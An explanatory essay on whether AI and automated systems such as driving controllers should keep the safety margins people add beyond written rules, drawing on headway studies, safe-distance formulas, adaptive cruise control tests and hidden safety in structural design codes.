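# Should AI systems keep the safety margins people add beyond the rules?

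## What margins beyond the rules are and why people keep them

People who do risky work often stop short of what the rules allow. A driver on a dry motorway leaves a three-second gap behind the car in front, although the usual British advice is two seconds. A doctor starts a frail eighty-year-old patient on half the labelled dose of a drug and raises it over some weeks. A chemical plant operator keeps a reactor ten degrees below the maximum temperature its licence allows. Holding back makes the journey longer, the treatment slower and the plant's output lower.

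Software now does some of this work, and its designers have to decide whether it should keep margins beyond the rules too. Most of the evidence for this decision is about people, including people who got better instruments or procedures, and little of it concerns AI directly.

A *rule* here is a written minimum, such as a law, a drug label, a technical standard or a licence condition. The *margin beyond the rule* is the extra distance from danger that a person or system keeps beyond what the rule requires. Some rules give no figure. The Florida Statutes' section *Following too closely* (2025) forbids car drivers to follow more closely than is "reasonable and prudent", though it does set 300 feet between trucks outside built-up areas. Other countries give figures for *time headway*, the seconds between the vehicle ahead passing a point and the follower reaching it. According to *Safe, Efficient,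 and Comfortable Velocity Control based on Reinforcement Learning* (2019), Germany recommends 1.8 seconds and fines drivers below 0.9, while Swedish police start fining at 1.0. A German driver at 1.4 seconds is therefore 0.5 seconds above the threshold for a fine but 0.4 seconds short of the recommendation, so whether she keeps a margin depends on which figure is treated as the rule. Britain's two-second gap is also advice, since The Highway Code's *General rules, techniques and advice for all drivers and riders* uses "MUST" for instructions backed by law and only "should" for the gap.

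A margin beyond the rules is different from a safety factor built into a rule. Standards for lifting gear require a chain to hold several times the maximum load allowed on it, so anyone who obeys the standard gets that margin automatically. Similarly, the Highway Code advises drivers to at least double the gap on wet roads and to increase it up to tenfold on ice. A driver who leaves four seconds in the rain is following this advice, not adding to it. An AI system that gave up every margin beyond the rules would still keep these built-in factors, but it might lose extra caution that the people who wrote the rules were counting on. The Highway Code describes the speed limit as an "absolute maximum" and tells drivers not to treat it as a target, which makes sense only if the people who wrote it expect drivers to add caution of their own.

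### What a margin may cover

The gap a driver keeps behind the car ahead can serve several purposes at once, and the driver could seldom say how much of it serves each one. *Empirical study on car-following characteristics of commercial automated vehicles* (Shi and Li, 2021) divides this gap into a time lag, which allows for slow response and for comfort, and a safety buffer, which allows for uncertainty about what the leading car will do. Margins outside traffic engineering serve other purposes as well.

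Part of a margin covers *personal uncertainty*, meaning doubt that comes from the actor's own limits in reaction time, eyesight, memory or skill. Chen, Fu and colleagues (2020), in *Mobile Phone Use in a Car-Following Situation*, put 53 young drivers in a simulator and had them answer messages while they followed another car. The drivers lengthened their headway by 0.41 seconds when they replied by voice and by 0.59 seconds when they typed. Knowingly or not, they left more room while the phone made them worse drivers. They still crashed 22 times during the harder typing task, compared with 11 times with no phone, and only the few who lengthened their headway by 60% or more fully made up for the added risk.

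Instrument error is another reason to keep a margin. Huang, Zhang and Peng (2018), in *Developing Robot Driver Etiquette Based on Naturalistic Human Driving Behavior*, used car-mounted cameras whose distance readings could be wrong by up to 10% at 90 metres. At 30 metres a second (108 km/h), that is an error of 0.3 seconds, so a system using such a camera would have to aim for about 3.3 seconds to be sure of a three-second gap. Better instruments reduce this allowance but do not eliminate it. Dikilitaş and Sayar (2026), in *Vehicle Following Distance Violation Detection with City Surveillance Cameras*, tested a roadside camera with an average headway error of only 0.057 seconds, and they still classed 4.5% of the vehicle pairs as too close to the 1.8-second threshold for an automatic decision.

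Other people's behaviour also takes up some of the room. *Empirical study of lane-changing behavior on three Chinese freeways* found that on one freeway section, when a car moved into a lane, the median headway of the driver now behind it fell from 2.81 seconds to 1.17. The following driver cannot prevent that drop by reacting quickly. The original gap also served the other driver, who moved into it. A margin that other people use or rely on is a *shared margin*, and legislators sometimes protect one explicitly. The Florida Statutes, for example, require vehicles in a convoy to leave enough space for any other vehicle to enter safely. A margin may also benefit people its keeper never thinks about. Zhou, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *Human adaptive variability stabilises collective traffic dynamics*, found that the widest gaps drivers leave grow disproportionately at higher speeds, and they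 argue that this slack may damp stop-and-go waves before they reach the cars further back.

An *unmodelled hazard* is a danger that the actor's calculation leaves out altogether, without assigning it even a small probability. The Highway Code tells drivers to be ready for a road that is blocked beyond a blind bend. A driver who sets a following distance by asking how hard the car ahead might brake has not considered a fallen tree round the bend, but an extra second of distance helps there too. Examples are awkward to give because a designer can add a hazard to the model once someone has named it. The remaining hazards are those nobody has named yet, so it is hard to argue about how large they are.

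Finally, people hold back for reasons that have little to do with safety. A driver may leave a longer gap for a smoother ride, since hard braking is unpleasant. A doctor may start with a low dose for fear of blame, because patients are more likely to complain about being harmed by the first dose than about staying ill for another fortnight. From outside, this looks just like concern for the patient. Such motives can also shorten a margin. Shi and Li suggest that carmakers choose fairly short headways for adaptive cruise control, which holds a set gap to the car ahead, because longer ones would invite other cars to cut in and would spoil the experience for buyers.

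### How much room drivers leave

All this assumes that people are cautious. Following distance is a good place to check because instruments have recorded it on a large scale, and the records show that drivers are often not cautious.

Huang and colleagues used data from 98 sedans in everyday use in Michigan. They picked out 75,353 stretches of highway driving in which one car followed another for more than 50 seconds with nobody cutting in, and calculated each driver's average headway. The mean across drivers was 1.42 seconds, and the middle half of drivers averaged between 1.21 and 1.60 seconds. On local roads the mean was 2.07 seconds. They also calculated the headway that each driver went below only 2.5% of the time. On highways this averaged 0.44 seconds across drivers, or about 13 metres at 108 km/h, so it reflects how closely ordinary drivers sometimes follow, rather than the behaviour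 of one reckless person.

The sample over-represents short gaps because it includes only distances up to 90 metres. At 108 km/h that is exactly three seconds, so the careful driver of the opening example would be excluded at any higher speed. But this limit cannot explain why so many of the remaining drivers keep well under two seconds, and a study using a different method found much the same result. In *Steady-State Car-Following Time Gaps*, Loulizi, Bichiou and Rakha (2019) studied seven drivers on an airport road near Washington, DC, using data from 2002. They measured from the rear of one car to the front of the next, which gives a figure roughly a sixth of a second shorter than the headway at motorway speed. Above 90 km/h, all seven drivers averaged less than two seconds. Seven drivers is a small sample, and one of them supplied over half the readings in the busiest speed band, but the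 median in that band, about 1.2 seconds, fits the Michigan figures well.

For German motorways, *Highway traffic data* (2019) analysed drone recordings of 110,381 vehicles. Two thirds came within two seconds of the vehicle ahead at least once while in view, and 31% fell below 0.9 seconds, the level at which fines begin. The 31% includes vehicles that were below 0.9 seconds only for an instant, perhaps because another driver had just pulled in ahead, and German law allows a few seconds to restore the gap when that happens. The share was 12.6% when the analysis left out slow traffic and counted only vehicles that stayed below 0.9 seconds for at least a full second.

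Official British figures show more drivers keeping the recommended gap. In the Department for Transport's *Vehicle speed compliance statistics for Great Britain* (2019), 74% of cars and 88% of articulated lorries left at least the recommended two seconds in 2018. The counts come from free-flowing roads, where many drivers probably had nobody close in front of them, whereas the Michigan and Washington studies covered only drivers who were following someone. The two sets of numbers are compatible, because most cars have plenty of room most of the time, but a driver who settles in behind another car tends to leave less than the recommended gap.

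Many drivers seem not to know how closely they are following. Loulizi and colleagues describe an experiment in which Taieb-Maimon and Shinar asked people to keep what they considered the minimum safe distance behind a lead car. The average gap was between 0.64 and 0.69 seconds at every speed tested. NRSPP's *FS1 Overview of Tailgating* (2025) summarises an Australian survey in which many drivers thought two to three seconds was enough even in poor conditions. British advice for a wet road starts at four seconds. Some of the shortfall is therefore misjudgement, not a deliberate choice to take a risk.

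Drivers as a group often break some speed limits but average well below others. The Department's *Vehicle speed compliance statistics for Great Britain* (2025) records that 44% of cars exceeded the limit on motorways in 2024, and 43% did so on 30 mph roads. On single carriageways with a 60 mph limit, cars averaged 51 mph. The counters were on clear stretches away from junctions, hills and sharp bends, so those obstacles do not explain the slower driving.

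There is also no single human margin that a designer could look up. One of the Washington drivers left gaps of between 0.48 and 2.99 seconds at the highest speeds. In a simulator study, *Automated-Truck Penetration Shapes Human Drivers' Car-Following Margins Near Motorway Ramps* (2026), the gap that drivers aimed for varied more between episodes within a drive than it did between drivers.

A machine that learns caution from people can learn to keep smaller margins than experts recommend. *Safe, Efficient, and Comfortable Velocity Control based on Reinforcement Learning* describes a car-following controller that learns by trial and error from a score. Part of the score rewards headways that were common in recorded American traffic, and that part peaks at about 1.3 seconds, half a second below the German recommendation that the paper cites. Because the designers used the typical human gap as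 their target, they copied its shortfall too. Imitation learning, which trains a system to reproduce recorded human behaviour, carries the same risk. Huang and colleagues, who want robot cars to fit the local driving culture, ran into this difficulty on Michigan highways, where people drove so far above the posted limits that a robot that respected them would be much slower than the traffic around it.

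Machines can also keep margins that are far too large. *Behavioral Safety Assessment towards Large-scale Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles, Part II* (2026) reports 120 test runs in which Autoware.Universe, an open-source driving system, stayed between 5.5 and 9.4 seconds behind a lead vehicle. The normal range ends at 2.2 seconds. The system hit nothing in those runs, but on a busy motorway a gap that long would encourage other drivers to cut in.

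### The question and three answers

Suppose the three-second driver hands control to a system that reacts in a small fraction of the time she needs. She kept some of her three seconds to allow for her slower reactions, and the system doesn't need that part. The *freed margin* is the room gained when a system can do the same task with less slack. If a system has less of the uncertainty that a margin covered, should the margin shrink?

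The answer also depends on the *cost ratio*, which is how much worse it is to have too little margin than too much, and on whether the system is *calibrated*. The cost ratio differs greatly between a reactor that could overheat and a patient who might wait an extra week for relief. A system is calibrated if its stated uncertainty matches how often and how far it is wrong. Without calibration, nobody can tell whether the system has less uncertainty than the person it replaces or only reports less. A driver who keeps a headway of 1.4 seconds, however, may have no surplus margin to give up, and faster reactions may only make an inadequate gap adequate.

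There are three main answers to whether AI systems should keep these margins. Some people would recalculate each margin from the system's own reactions, sensors and brakes, for instance with a stopping-distance formula, and accept the result whether it is shorter or longer than the human one. Others would keep the margins people left, arguing that nobody has a full list of what those margins protect or who has come to depend on them. A third group would sort each margin by what it protects and shrink only the part that covered a human weakness the system has been shown not to share.

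## The case for recalculating margins from the system's own abilities

People who would recalculate margins reason roughly like this:

1. A margin covers uncertainty about what will happen and how well the actor will cope.
2. The system has less of this uncertainty than the person it replaces.
3. Margin beyond what the remaining uncertainty requires still costs something.
4. The system should therefore keep a smaller margin than the person did.

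By the same reasoning the margin should grow wherever the system is worse than the person, so someone has to measure the system first.

Larger safety margins reduce the number of cars a busy road can carry. A lane of cars that all keep a three-second headway carries 1,200 cars an hour, and halving the headway doubles that figure. *Adaptive Cruise Control in Autonomous Vehicles* (2025), a review of the field, gives a limit of about 4,000 an hour for a lane in which every car exchanges data with the others by radio. Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua, who all worked at Mobileye, a maker of driver-assistance systems, add a safety argument in *On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars* (2017). They argue that an overly defensive car would confuse the human drivers around it as well as block traffic. In medicine, too cautious a dose can leave a patient's illness untreated.

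### How large the margin should be

Economists have a standard answer to problems of this kind, which they usually illustrate with a news-seller deciding how many papers to buy. It also works for distances. Suppose a car estimates how much room it needs and adds a margin to that estimate. The errors in its estimates follow a bell curve centred on zero, and their standard deviation, σ, measures their spread. Each metre of unnecessary margin carries a penalty of 1 unit, and each metre of shortfall carries a penalty of 99.

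One more metre wastes 1 unit if the margin was already big enough and saves 99 units if it was not. Adding metres therefore pays until the chance that the margin is big enough reaches 99%. On a bell curve that point lies 2.33 standard deviations above the centre. Statisticians call this multiple z, and the rule is:

best margin = z × σ

For a cost ratio of k to 1, z is set so that errors stay below the margin with probability k/(k + 1). At 99 to 1, z is about 2.33, so a driver or system with a spread of 10 m needs a margin of 23.3 m, and a better system with a spread of 4 m needs 9.3 m. The better system is just as cautious with 14 m less margin, because both margins are too small once in a hundred times.

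Someone might want the system to be more cautious than the person. Raising its cost ratio to 9,999 to 1 lifts z to 3.72 and the margin to 14.9 m, still well below the old margin of 23.3 m. The ratio would have to exceed 300 million to 1 before the system needed the full old margin.

That last figure deserves little trust, because it assumes that errors follow a bell curve even in the rarest cases. The rule also needs the right σ. If a system estimates σ as 4 m when it is really 10 m, its margin will be too small about 18% of the time. The harm from a crash also jumps the moment the cars touch, rather than rising by 99 units a metre, so a realistic ratio is very high, and the answer then depends on events too rare for anyone to have measured well. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues want no more than one death in a billion hours of driving, a thousandth of the rate they give for human drivers. They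 calculate that checking this on the road would take about 30 billion miles, and that every change to the planning software would mean starting again. They replace the statistics with a worst case defined in advance.

### A safe following distance, step by step

In the simplest case of their model, Responsibility-Sensitive Safety, one car follows another along a single lane and the leader brakes suddenly. The follower needs a moment to respond, and at worst it is speeding up during that moment. Then it brakes too, and both cars stop. The safe distance is the shortest starting gap between the leader's rear bumper and the follower's front bumper that avoids a collision.

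The calculation uses six quantities:

- v is the follower's speed when the leader starts to brake, and u is the leader's speed at that moment.
- ρ (rho) is the follower's response time, from the leader's first braking to its own.
- a is the most the follower might accelerate during the response time.
- b is the weakest braking the follower will apply after that.
- B is the hardest braking the follower allows for in the leader.

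During the response time the follower covers vρ + ½aρ² and reaches a speed of v + aρ. Stopping from that speed takes a further (v + aρ)²/2b. The leader meanwhile travels u²/2B before it stops. The gap has to make up the difference:

d = vρ + ½aρ² + (v + aρ)²/2b − u²/2B

If the result is negative, the safe distance is zero. Comparing the two stopping points is enough because b is smaller than B in the model. Once the cars reach equal speeds, the leader slows faster and the gap keeps closing until both have stopped, so the gap is smallest either at the start or at the end.

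Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues prove that a car which responds in this way whenever the gap falls below d will never hit the car ahead, as long as the leader never brakes harder than B or rolls backwards. *Slow Down, Move Over* (2023) uses KeYmaera X, a program for proving statements about moving systems, to prove that the rule prevents collisions. Both proofs apply to a real car only to the extent that its sensors and brakes match the numbers in the equations.

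Suppose two cars are travelling at 30 m/s (108 km/h), and the follower does not accelerate before it brakes. The leader can brake at 8 m/s² and the follower at 6 m/s², so the leader needs 56 m to stop and the follower needs 75 m. The follower must leave a gap of 19 m to cover that difference, plus the distance it travels before braking. A person who takes 1.5 seconds to respond travels 45 m in that time and needs a gap of about 64 m. A machine that responds in 0.3 seconds travels 9 m and needs about 28 m. The machine's faster reaction accounts for the whole 36 m reduction, and no further gain in reaction speed would remove the 19 m due to unequal brakes. If the follower might be accelerating at 2 m/s² before it brakes, the gaps become 82 m and 31 m, so ignoring acceleration understates the gap more for the slower responder.

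The Michigan drivers in the previous section kept an average highway headway of 1.42 seconds, which leaves about 38 m of clear road at this speed. That is 26 m less than the person needs and 10 m more than the machine needs. The machine's 28 m is a headway of about 1.1 seconds, which is above the level at which German police fine drivers but far below the 1.8 seconds that Germany recommends. A recalculated margin can therefore conflict with official advice even when the arithmetic is right.

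Once the part of the margin that covers reaction time has shrunk, most of the rest depends on braking distance, which the machine may be no better than a person at estimating.

| Case at 30 m/s | Distance before braking | Due to unequal brakes | Safe distance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Person, 1.5 s response | 45 m | 19 m | 64 m |
| Machine, 0.3 s response | 9 m | 19 m | 28 m |
| Machine, leader can brake at 10 m/s² | 9 m | 30 m | 39 m |
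| Machine, own brakes manage only 4 m/s² | 9 m | 56 m | 65 m |
| Machine, leader could stop instantly | 9 m | 75 m | 84 m |

Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues concede that a follower cannot know how hard the car ahead can brake. Allowing for a leader that stops instantly would make normal traffic impossible, so they want regulators to set a reasonable value for its braking. They also expect robotic cars to brake harder than typical drivers do, which would reduce the 19 m as well. In the fourth row, however, the follower is on a wet patch and the leader is on dry road, and a machine with very fast reactions needs as much room as an attentive person does on a dry day. *Autonomous Vehicles Meet the Physical World* (2019) finds that conditions vary so much that guaranteeing safety is hard without making the car too cautious to be useful.

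The same method can show that a fixed rule is too lax. Elli and Weast (2021), in *Analysis of draft EU ADS Performance Requirements*, criticised a proposed European rule for automated cars changing lanes. Under the draft, a car coming up from behind had to be at least four seconds from a collision, at its current closing speed, when the lane change ended. They calculated that, with braking at 6 m/s², four seconds is about right at 86 km/h and too short at any higher speed, while 0.8 seconds would be enough at 18 km/h. Both worked for Intel, which then owned Mobileye, so they had an interest in regulators adopting this approach, but anyone can check their arithmetic.

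Some engineers who use such formulas still keep human distances. Jin (2025), in *The Missing Link in Automated Vehicle Safety*, presents a car-following model with a safety proof and seven settings, including reaction time and braking limits. But Jin still wants automated cars to stop over roughly the distances people use, about 300 m from highway speed. Traffic lights and junctions suit human braking, and a car that brakes much earlier or later than a person would can leave nearby drivers unable either to stop or to cross safely.

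### Human driving replayed with machine reactions

Critics of automated cars used to say that a car keeping a safe distance would leave so much room that others would constantly cut in. Althoff and Lösch (2016), in *Can Automated Road Vehicles Harmonize with Traffic Flow*, tested this at the Technical University of Munich using recordings from two American roads on June mornings in 2005. The recordings covered 2,442 vehicles on Lankershim Boulevard and 6,101 on US Highway 101. Keeping every vehicle in its recorded position, they calculated whether the gap ahead was safe for a person who needs two seconds to respond and for a machine that needs 0.3 seconds.

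Althoff and Lösch found that 51.6% of the gaps that human drivers left on the boulevard, and 61.0% on the highway, were too short for the drivers' own abilities. For a machine's reactions, only 3.3% and 1.1% were too short. Just after another vehicle had cut in, 48.3% and 78.6% of the gaps were unsafe for a person, compared with 10.6% and 14.1% for a machine. They also found that many drivers moved into gaps that were already too short, so following closely does not keep other cars out.

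All these percentages leave out gaps of more than five times the safe distance. The machine's safe distance is shorter, so this cut-off discards more of its safe gaps, and the true contrast is probably larger than the reported one.

The assumptions about braking and reactions matter more. Althoff and Lösch assume that every vehicle can brake equally hard, at 8 m/s², reasoning that tyres differ little on the same dry road. For two cars at the same speed, the safe distance is then the speed multiplied by the response time. At 30 m/s the machine would need only 9 m, compared with 28 m in the example above. The difference is smaller in slow rush-hour traffic, but at 10 m/s the unequal brakes of that example would still raise the machine's safe distance from 3 m to 5 m, and some of the gaps counted as safe would be too short.

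The two-second figure for people is a compromise between the roughly one second that most drivers take to react and the 2.2 or 2.3 seconds they take to reach full braking. A shorter figure would make the human drivers look better. The 0.3-second figure came from the researchers' own work with automated cars, because nobody had published an average. Using 0.2 or 0.4 seconds gave similar results. The researchers also assumed that the automated car tracks every vehicle around it perfectly.

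The replay therefore supports the claim that faster reactions reduce the distance a car needs. But the simulated machines all kept the human gaps, leaving all the spare distance as extra safety margin, so the replay does not support driving any closer.

### What commercial cruise control has delivered

Adaptive cruise control is the nearest thing to a large trial of recalculated gaps. It is only indirect evidence about more capable AI, because it is mostly conventional control engineering and a driver has to supervise it. *Understanding Collective Stability of ACC Systems* (Korbmacher, Khound and Tordeux, 2025) reviews early simulations with promising results. One predicted 13% more traffic flow if 40% of cars kept a one-second gap, and another predicted that congestion would almost disappear once 20% of cars had a suitable system.

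*A unified dynamical modeling framework for cruise control and adaptive cruise control* (2026) reports that production cars with adaptive cruise control tend to keep longer gaps than typical drivers, which reduces the traffic a road can carry. Shi and Li drove two Lincolns at 45 to 55 mph in Florida and measured average gaps of 1.02 to 2.20 seconds, depending on the setting. Using their model, they estimated the shortest workable gap at 0.46 to 0.60 seconds. In *Requiem on the positive effects of commercial adaptive cruise control*, Ciuffo, Mattas and colleagues (2021) tested ten cars on a Hungarian proving ground at 30 to 60 km/h. At 30 km/h, some gaps exceeded two seconds even on the shortest setting.

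One reason is that these systems do not react quickly. Ciuffo and colleagues estimated response times of 1 to 1.5 seconds, and Korbmacher and colleagues cite Swedish tests that found 1.7 to 2.5 seconds. They attribute the delay to manufacturers' preference for a smooth ride. In the worked example, response times of 1 to 2.5 seconds require gaps of 49 to 94 m, compared with 64 m for the person. A supporter of recalculation can fairly answer that the method is sound and these cars have little margin to free. The measurements also describe routine following. Shi and Li found that the smooth part of the controller covers only gentle speed changes, of about 0.5 m/s², and infer that emergency stops depend on other mechanisms, which may well act faster.

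That answer leaves out what happens in a line of cars. A line is *string stable* if a small change of speed shrinks as it passes from car to car, and unstable if it grows. In an experiment that Korbmacher and colleagues describe, a 6 mph change at the front of a line of eight cars grew to 19 mph at the back, and the last car slowed below the minimum speed at which its system works. For one of the simplest controllers they analyse, the line is stable only if the time gap between cars is at least twice the time a car takes to adjust its speed. The 28 m gap in the example, which is 0.93 seconds at 30 m/s, would be stable only if the car adjusted in less than half a second.

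Shi and Li calculated that their Lincolns would need gaps of 4.5 to 5.4 seconds to be stable at the higher speeds, about ten times the shortest workable gap. In Hungary, the disturbance more than doubled along the line of cars on the short gap setting and fell by almost half on the long one. A formula for two cars leaves out how a disturbance changes along a line, so it can give a distance that prevents collisions but leaves drivers further back in stop-and-go traffic.

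Zhou and colleagues likewise simulated a fleet with one commercial system and found that its speeds varied three times as much as those of human drivers. But the simulated cars had a typical acceleration of 6.69 m/s², a magnitude close to that of emergency braking and implausible for any car on sale. This result therefore deserves less weight than the road tests.

People have an advantage here unrelated to reaction time. *openACC. An open database of car-following experiments* (2020) points out that an attentive driver in congestion can see many cars ahead and start adjusting before the nearest one brakes. Engineers can copy this with radar. In *Multianticipation for string stable Adaptive Cruise Control and increased motorway capacity*, Donà, Mattas and colleagues (2022) found that monitoring two vehicles ahead is enough for stability in a wide range of situations. Radio links between cars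 go further. Korbmacher and colleagues describe small trials in which these links cut the gap to 0.6 seconds, from the usual 1.1 to 2.2.

Short gaps are possible even without such links. *Fundamental Diagrams of Commercial Adaptive Cruise Control* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2021) reports capacities above 3,500 vehicles an hour at the minimum setting, equivalent to a headway of about one second. At that setting, changes of speed travelled back through the traffic at an average of 100 km/h. The researchers warn that human drivers are not used to waves that fast and may be at risk from them.

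### Hazards the system does not see

A fast reaction doesn't help until the system has detected the hazard. In the safe-distance formula, the response time starts when the vehicle in front brakes, so it includes the time the following vehicle takes to recognise the braking. At 30 m/s, each extra second adds 30 m to the safe distance. A system that takes 1.2 seconds longer than expected to recognise the braking therefore loses the whole 36 m that its quick reaction saved.

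Ciuffo and colleagues saw a failure of this kind. On a curve, some of the cars stopped detecting the vehicle ahead, showed an empty road on the dashboard and accelerated towards their set speed. The drivers had chosen the longest gap setting, and this larger margin made the perception problem worse because it put the vehicle ahead far enough away to leave the sensors' view round the bend.

Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues treat sensing mistakes and planning mistakes separately, and their proof covers only planning. For sensing, they rely on at least two independent subsystems that can each detect any given object, and on tests against large sets of recorded data. This separation is reasonable, but it means the 28 m is safe only for a car whose sensing someone has already shown to be good enough.

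The z rule also works poorly for missed hazards. It is designed for errors that cluster around a typical size, but a perception system may respond in 0.3 seconds almost every time and occasionally not at all. At a cost ratio of 99 to 1, a car that overlooks one stationary vehicle in a thousand gets nearly the same margin as a car that overlooks none, because failures rarer than one in a hundred barely affect the result. Raising the cost ratio does not help much, since no following distance is long enough for a car that never brakes. Supporters of recalculation would instead fix the sensors and slow the car down wherever its view is limited.

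People miss hazards too, as the drivers who crashed while typing on their phones showed, so the relevant comparison is how often people and automated systems each miss them. The crash records of driverless taxis are better evidence of this than any formula. A longer gap still helps if someone or something else notices the danger in time. In several of the Hungarian tests, the driver or the automatic emergency brake intervened to prevent a possible crash, although Ciuffo and colleagues acknowledge that some of those interventions may have been overcautious.

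## The case for keeping the margins people left

A recalculated margin covers only what went into the calculation. People who would keep human margins doubt that anyone can list everything a margin does, so they expect an AI system that trims one to remove some protection nobody knew about. Most of their evidence comes from structural engineering, where designers have been replacing rough methods with more exact ones for over a century. That evidence is not about AI, but the choice is similar. When a better method shows that a beam could be thinner, someone has to decide whether to change it.

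### Hidden safety in design codes

A rule may be adequate only because people are more cautious than it requires. Suppose a bend with a 40 mph limit has a good safety record because most drivers take it at 30. A system that drove at exactly 40 would obey the limit, but nobody could tell from that record whether 40 is safe.

Building codes have a well-studied relative of this problem, although there the unrecorded caution lies in the calculations that the code prescribes, not in the behaviour of the people who use it. Under the Eurocodes, the European standards for structural design, an engineer starts from a deliberately high estimate of each load. For wind pressure this is the level that the wind has a 2% chance of exceeding in any year. The engineer multiplies the load by one safety factor, which is 1.5 for wind, divides the strength of the material by another, and checks that

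load × load factor ≤ strength ÷ strength factor

Structural design codes also contain a source of safety, beyond these two factors, that does not appear in the formula. To keep the calculations simple, code writers chose methods that tend to overstate loads and understate strength. In *Hidden safety in structural design codes*, Teichgräber, Köhler and Straub (2022) call the resulting surplus hidden safety. Each time code writers revised a code, they set its factors to give about the same reliability as the old one. They were fitting the factors to structures that already contained the surplus, so they never had to measure it.

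Suppose an engineer replaces the code's wind formulas with site measurements and wind tunnel tests. The new estimates scatter less, so fewer structures turn out too weak by chance. But they also lose the formulas' upward bias, so structures built with the same safety factor of 1.5 are weaker on average. If the second effect is larger, the new design is more likely to fail, and an engineer who thinks only about accuracy will miss this.

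Teichgräber (2024), in *On the edge of structural code development*, a doctoral thesis at the Technical University of Munich, calculated the size of both effects. The code's wind load is a product of four quantities. In the thesis, their true values average 80%, 80%, 90% and 100% of the code's values, so the true load is about 58% of the code's. The table shows what happens when an engineer replaces each quantity with a more exact estimate.

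| Quantity made more exact | Average design strength, compared with the code | Chance of failure, compared with the code | Extra wind factor that restores the old safety | Design strength with that factor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wind pressure at the site | 80% | 1.08 times | 1.01 | 81% |
| Effect of terrain and height | 84% | 3.05 times | 1.19 | 95% |
| Effect of the building's shape | 92% | 1.50 times | 1.06 | 95% |
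| Effect of gusts and swaying | 100% | 0.80 times | 0.97 | 97% |
| All four | 62% | 4.22 times | 1.20 | 70% |

The code has no bias in its treatment of gusts and swaying, so better estimates there only helped, cutting the chance of failure by a fifth. For wind pressure at the site, the gain in accuracy almost made up for a 20% cut in strength. Most of the increase in the chance of failure came from terrain and height, where the evidence is weakest. Teichgräber checked the bias in wind pressure against records from 265 German weather stations but found no data on the bias for terrain and height and relied on an earlier researcher's estimate, so the figure of 4.22 is rough.

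A second calculation, by Teichgräber, compared designs for 27 variants of concrete motorway bridges, first using the Eurocode's traffic loads and then using loads from a simulation of 100 years of traffic. The designs based on simulated loads needed 29% less reinforcing steel. In a simplified model of such bridges, the average annual chance of failure rose from 4.9 to 31 in 100 million, which is still tiny but about six times as high.

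These results can also support recalculation. With the extra factor of 1.20, the wind designs are as safe as before and still need only 70% of the strength, so the mistake was to update only half of the calculation. But working out that factor requires knowing how far both the old and the new method are from the truth. Teichgräber calls this the most challenging part, and the factor is sensitive to it. Nobody has done the equivalent calculation for how much traffic law relies on drivers' own caution, and operators under pressure to use up slack may not wait for one.

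The thesis also contains a result that gives more support to keeping the margins. Teichgräber assumed that traffic loads on existing bridges had risen by 30% and used the simulation to decide which bridges could stay in service. Of these bridges, 69% passed, and their average chance of failure was 1.7 in 100 million a year, lower than the original 4.9. The bridges that passed kept whatever strength they had beyond what the simulation required. A better model can find the places where an old margin is too small without removing it anywhere else. The designer of a driving system could do the same by treating the gap human drivers leave as a minimum and lengthening it wherever the system calculates that a longer one is needed.

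Engineers also exceed the building code directly, though the surplus may do little for safety. Moynihan and Allwood (2014), in *Utilization of structural steel in buildings*, examined 10,130 beams in 23 British building designs and found that the average beam used only 40% of the capacity the code allowed. They attribute most of this excess to designers who repeat a few beam sizes throughout a building to save labour, and they say it adds nothing to safety. Their figures partly support this, because on average 18% of the beams in a building were above 80% of capacity, and spare strength in a lightly loaded beam at the edge of a floor does not necessarily help a heavily loaded one in the middle.

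### Hazards outside the calculation

Supporters of safety margins also argue that margins protect against hazards nobody has modelled. Doorn and Hansson (2011), in *Should probabilistic design replace safety factors?*, compare safety factors with probabilistic risk assessment, which estimates how likely each kind of failure is and how much harm it would do. They conclude that the two methods complement each other. They find probabilistic assessment particularly useful for setting priorities and judging what a safety measure achieves, but they think most applications involve too much uncertainty for it to give an objective probability of failure. They consider safety factors indispensable for dangers to which nobody can assign a meaningful probability. *Safety, Reliability and Structural Design* argues instead that the probability of failure should replace the conventional safety factor because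 it is the only rational measure of safety.

The Munich bridges show why Doorn and Hansson are wary. For bridges designed with the standard traffic loads, a detailed analysis put the chance of failure between 10⁻¹⁷ and 10⁻¹⁴ a year. Taken literally, the lower figure means one collapse in about seven million times the age of the universe. The calculation covers bending and shear under traffic and the bridge's own weight, but not a lorry hitting a pier or an engineer misplacing a decimal point. Teichgräber and colleagues note that reliability calculations usually leave out human error.

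A recalculated margin can be more dangerous than the original, even at the same calculated risk, if the calculation leaves out a hazard. In the previous section's example, the driver's margin of 23.3 m and the better system's 9.3 m were each too small one time in a hundred. Suppose spilt diesel on the road, which neither calculation included, uses up 12 m of each margin. The driver has 11.3 m left, and ordinary errors exceed that about 13% of the time. The system is 2.7 m short before ordinary errors are counted, and it fails about 75% of the time.

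The system would need a margin of 16.5 m to bring its chance of failure back to 13%. The driver's margin is 23.3 m, so even here the better system can give up some margin. But calculating the 16.5 m requires knowing about the 12 m, and the larger the unmodelled hazard, the closer the system's margin has to be to the full human margin. In radiotherapy, for example, a margin turned out to cover an error that nobody had noticed.

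Extra room or strength helps only if it is the right kind. On 16 May 1968 a gas explosion on the 18th floor of Ronan Point, a 22-storey block of flats in east London, blew out a load-bearing wall. The floors above fell, and their weight brought down the whole corner of the building. According to Hansard (1968), the minister told Parliament that the local authority had certified that the building met the by-laws, and that the by-laws had since proved unsatisfactory. The inquiry, as quoted in Building's *What went wrong and why* (1968), blamed a widespread belief that a building which met the regulations and codes "must be deemed safe". The inquiry wanted steel ties at the joints and a layout that let loads take another path if one part failed, rather than thicker walls throughout.

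The Tacoma Narrows suspension bridge in Washington State, which the wind destroyed in 1940, also lacked a margin of stiffness. WSDOT's *Tacoma Narrows Bridge history* reports that investigators blamed its "excessive flexibility" and found that engineers understood little about the aerodynamic forces involved. Making the bridge stronger against ordinary loads would not necessarily have made its deck stiff enough. Similarly, a long following gap helps a driver with many dangers ahead but hardly any to the side.

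Vrouwenvelder (2014), in *Reliability based structural design*, divides hazards into those that designers foresee and deal with, those they know in principle but overlook, and those that nobody could have foreseen. He considers the last group very rare and thinks that forgotten or underestimated hazards matter more. This weakens the case for a general margin, because designers can put forgotten hazards on a checklist. He also suggests that, with a reasonable estimate of the initial damage, whatever its cause, designers might be able to use ordinary optimisation to decide how much protection to add against the unexpected. Thorburn and MacArthur add that gross errors in design or construction endanger the public more than the exact size of safety factors does. If they are right, money for safety should go to checking for such errors.

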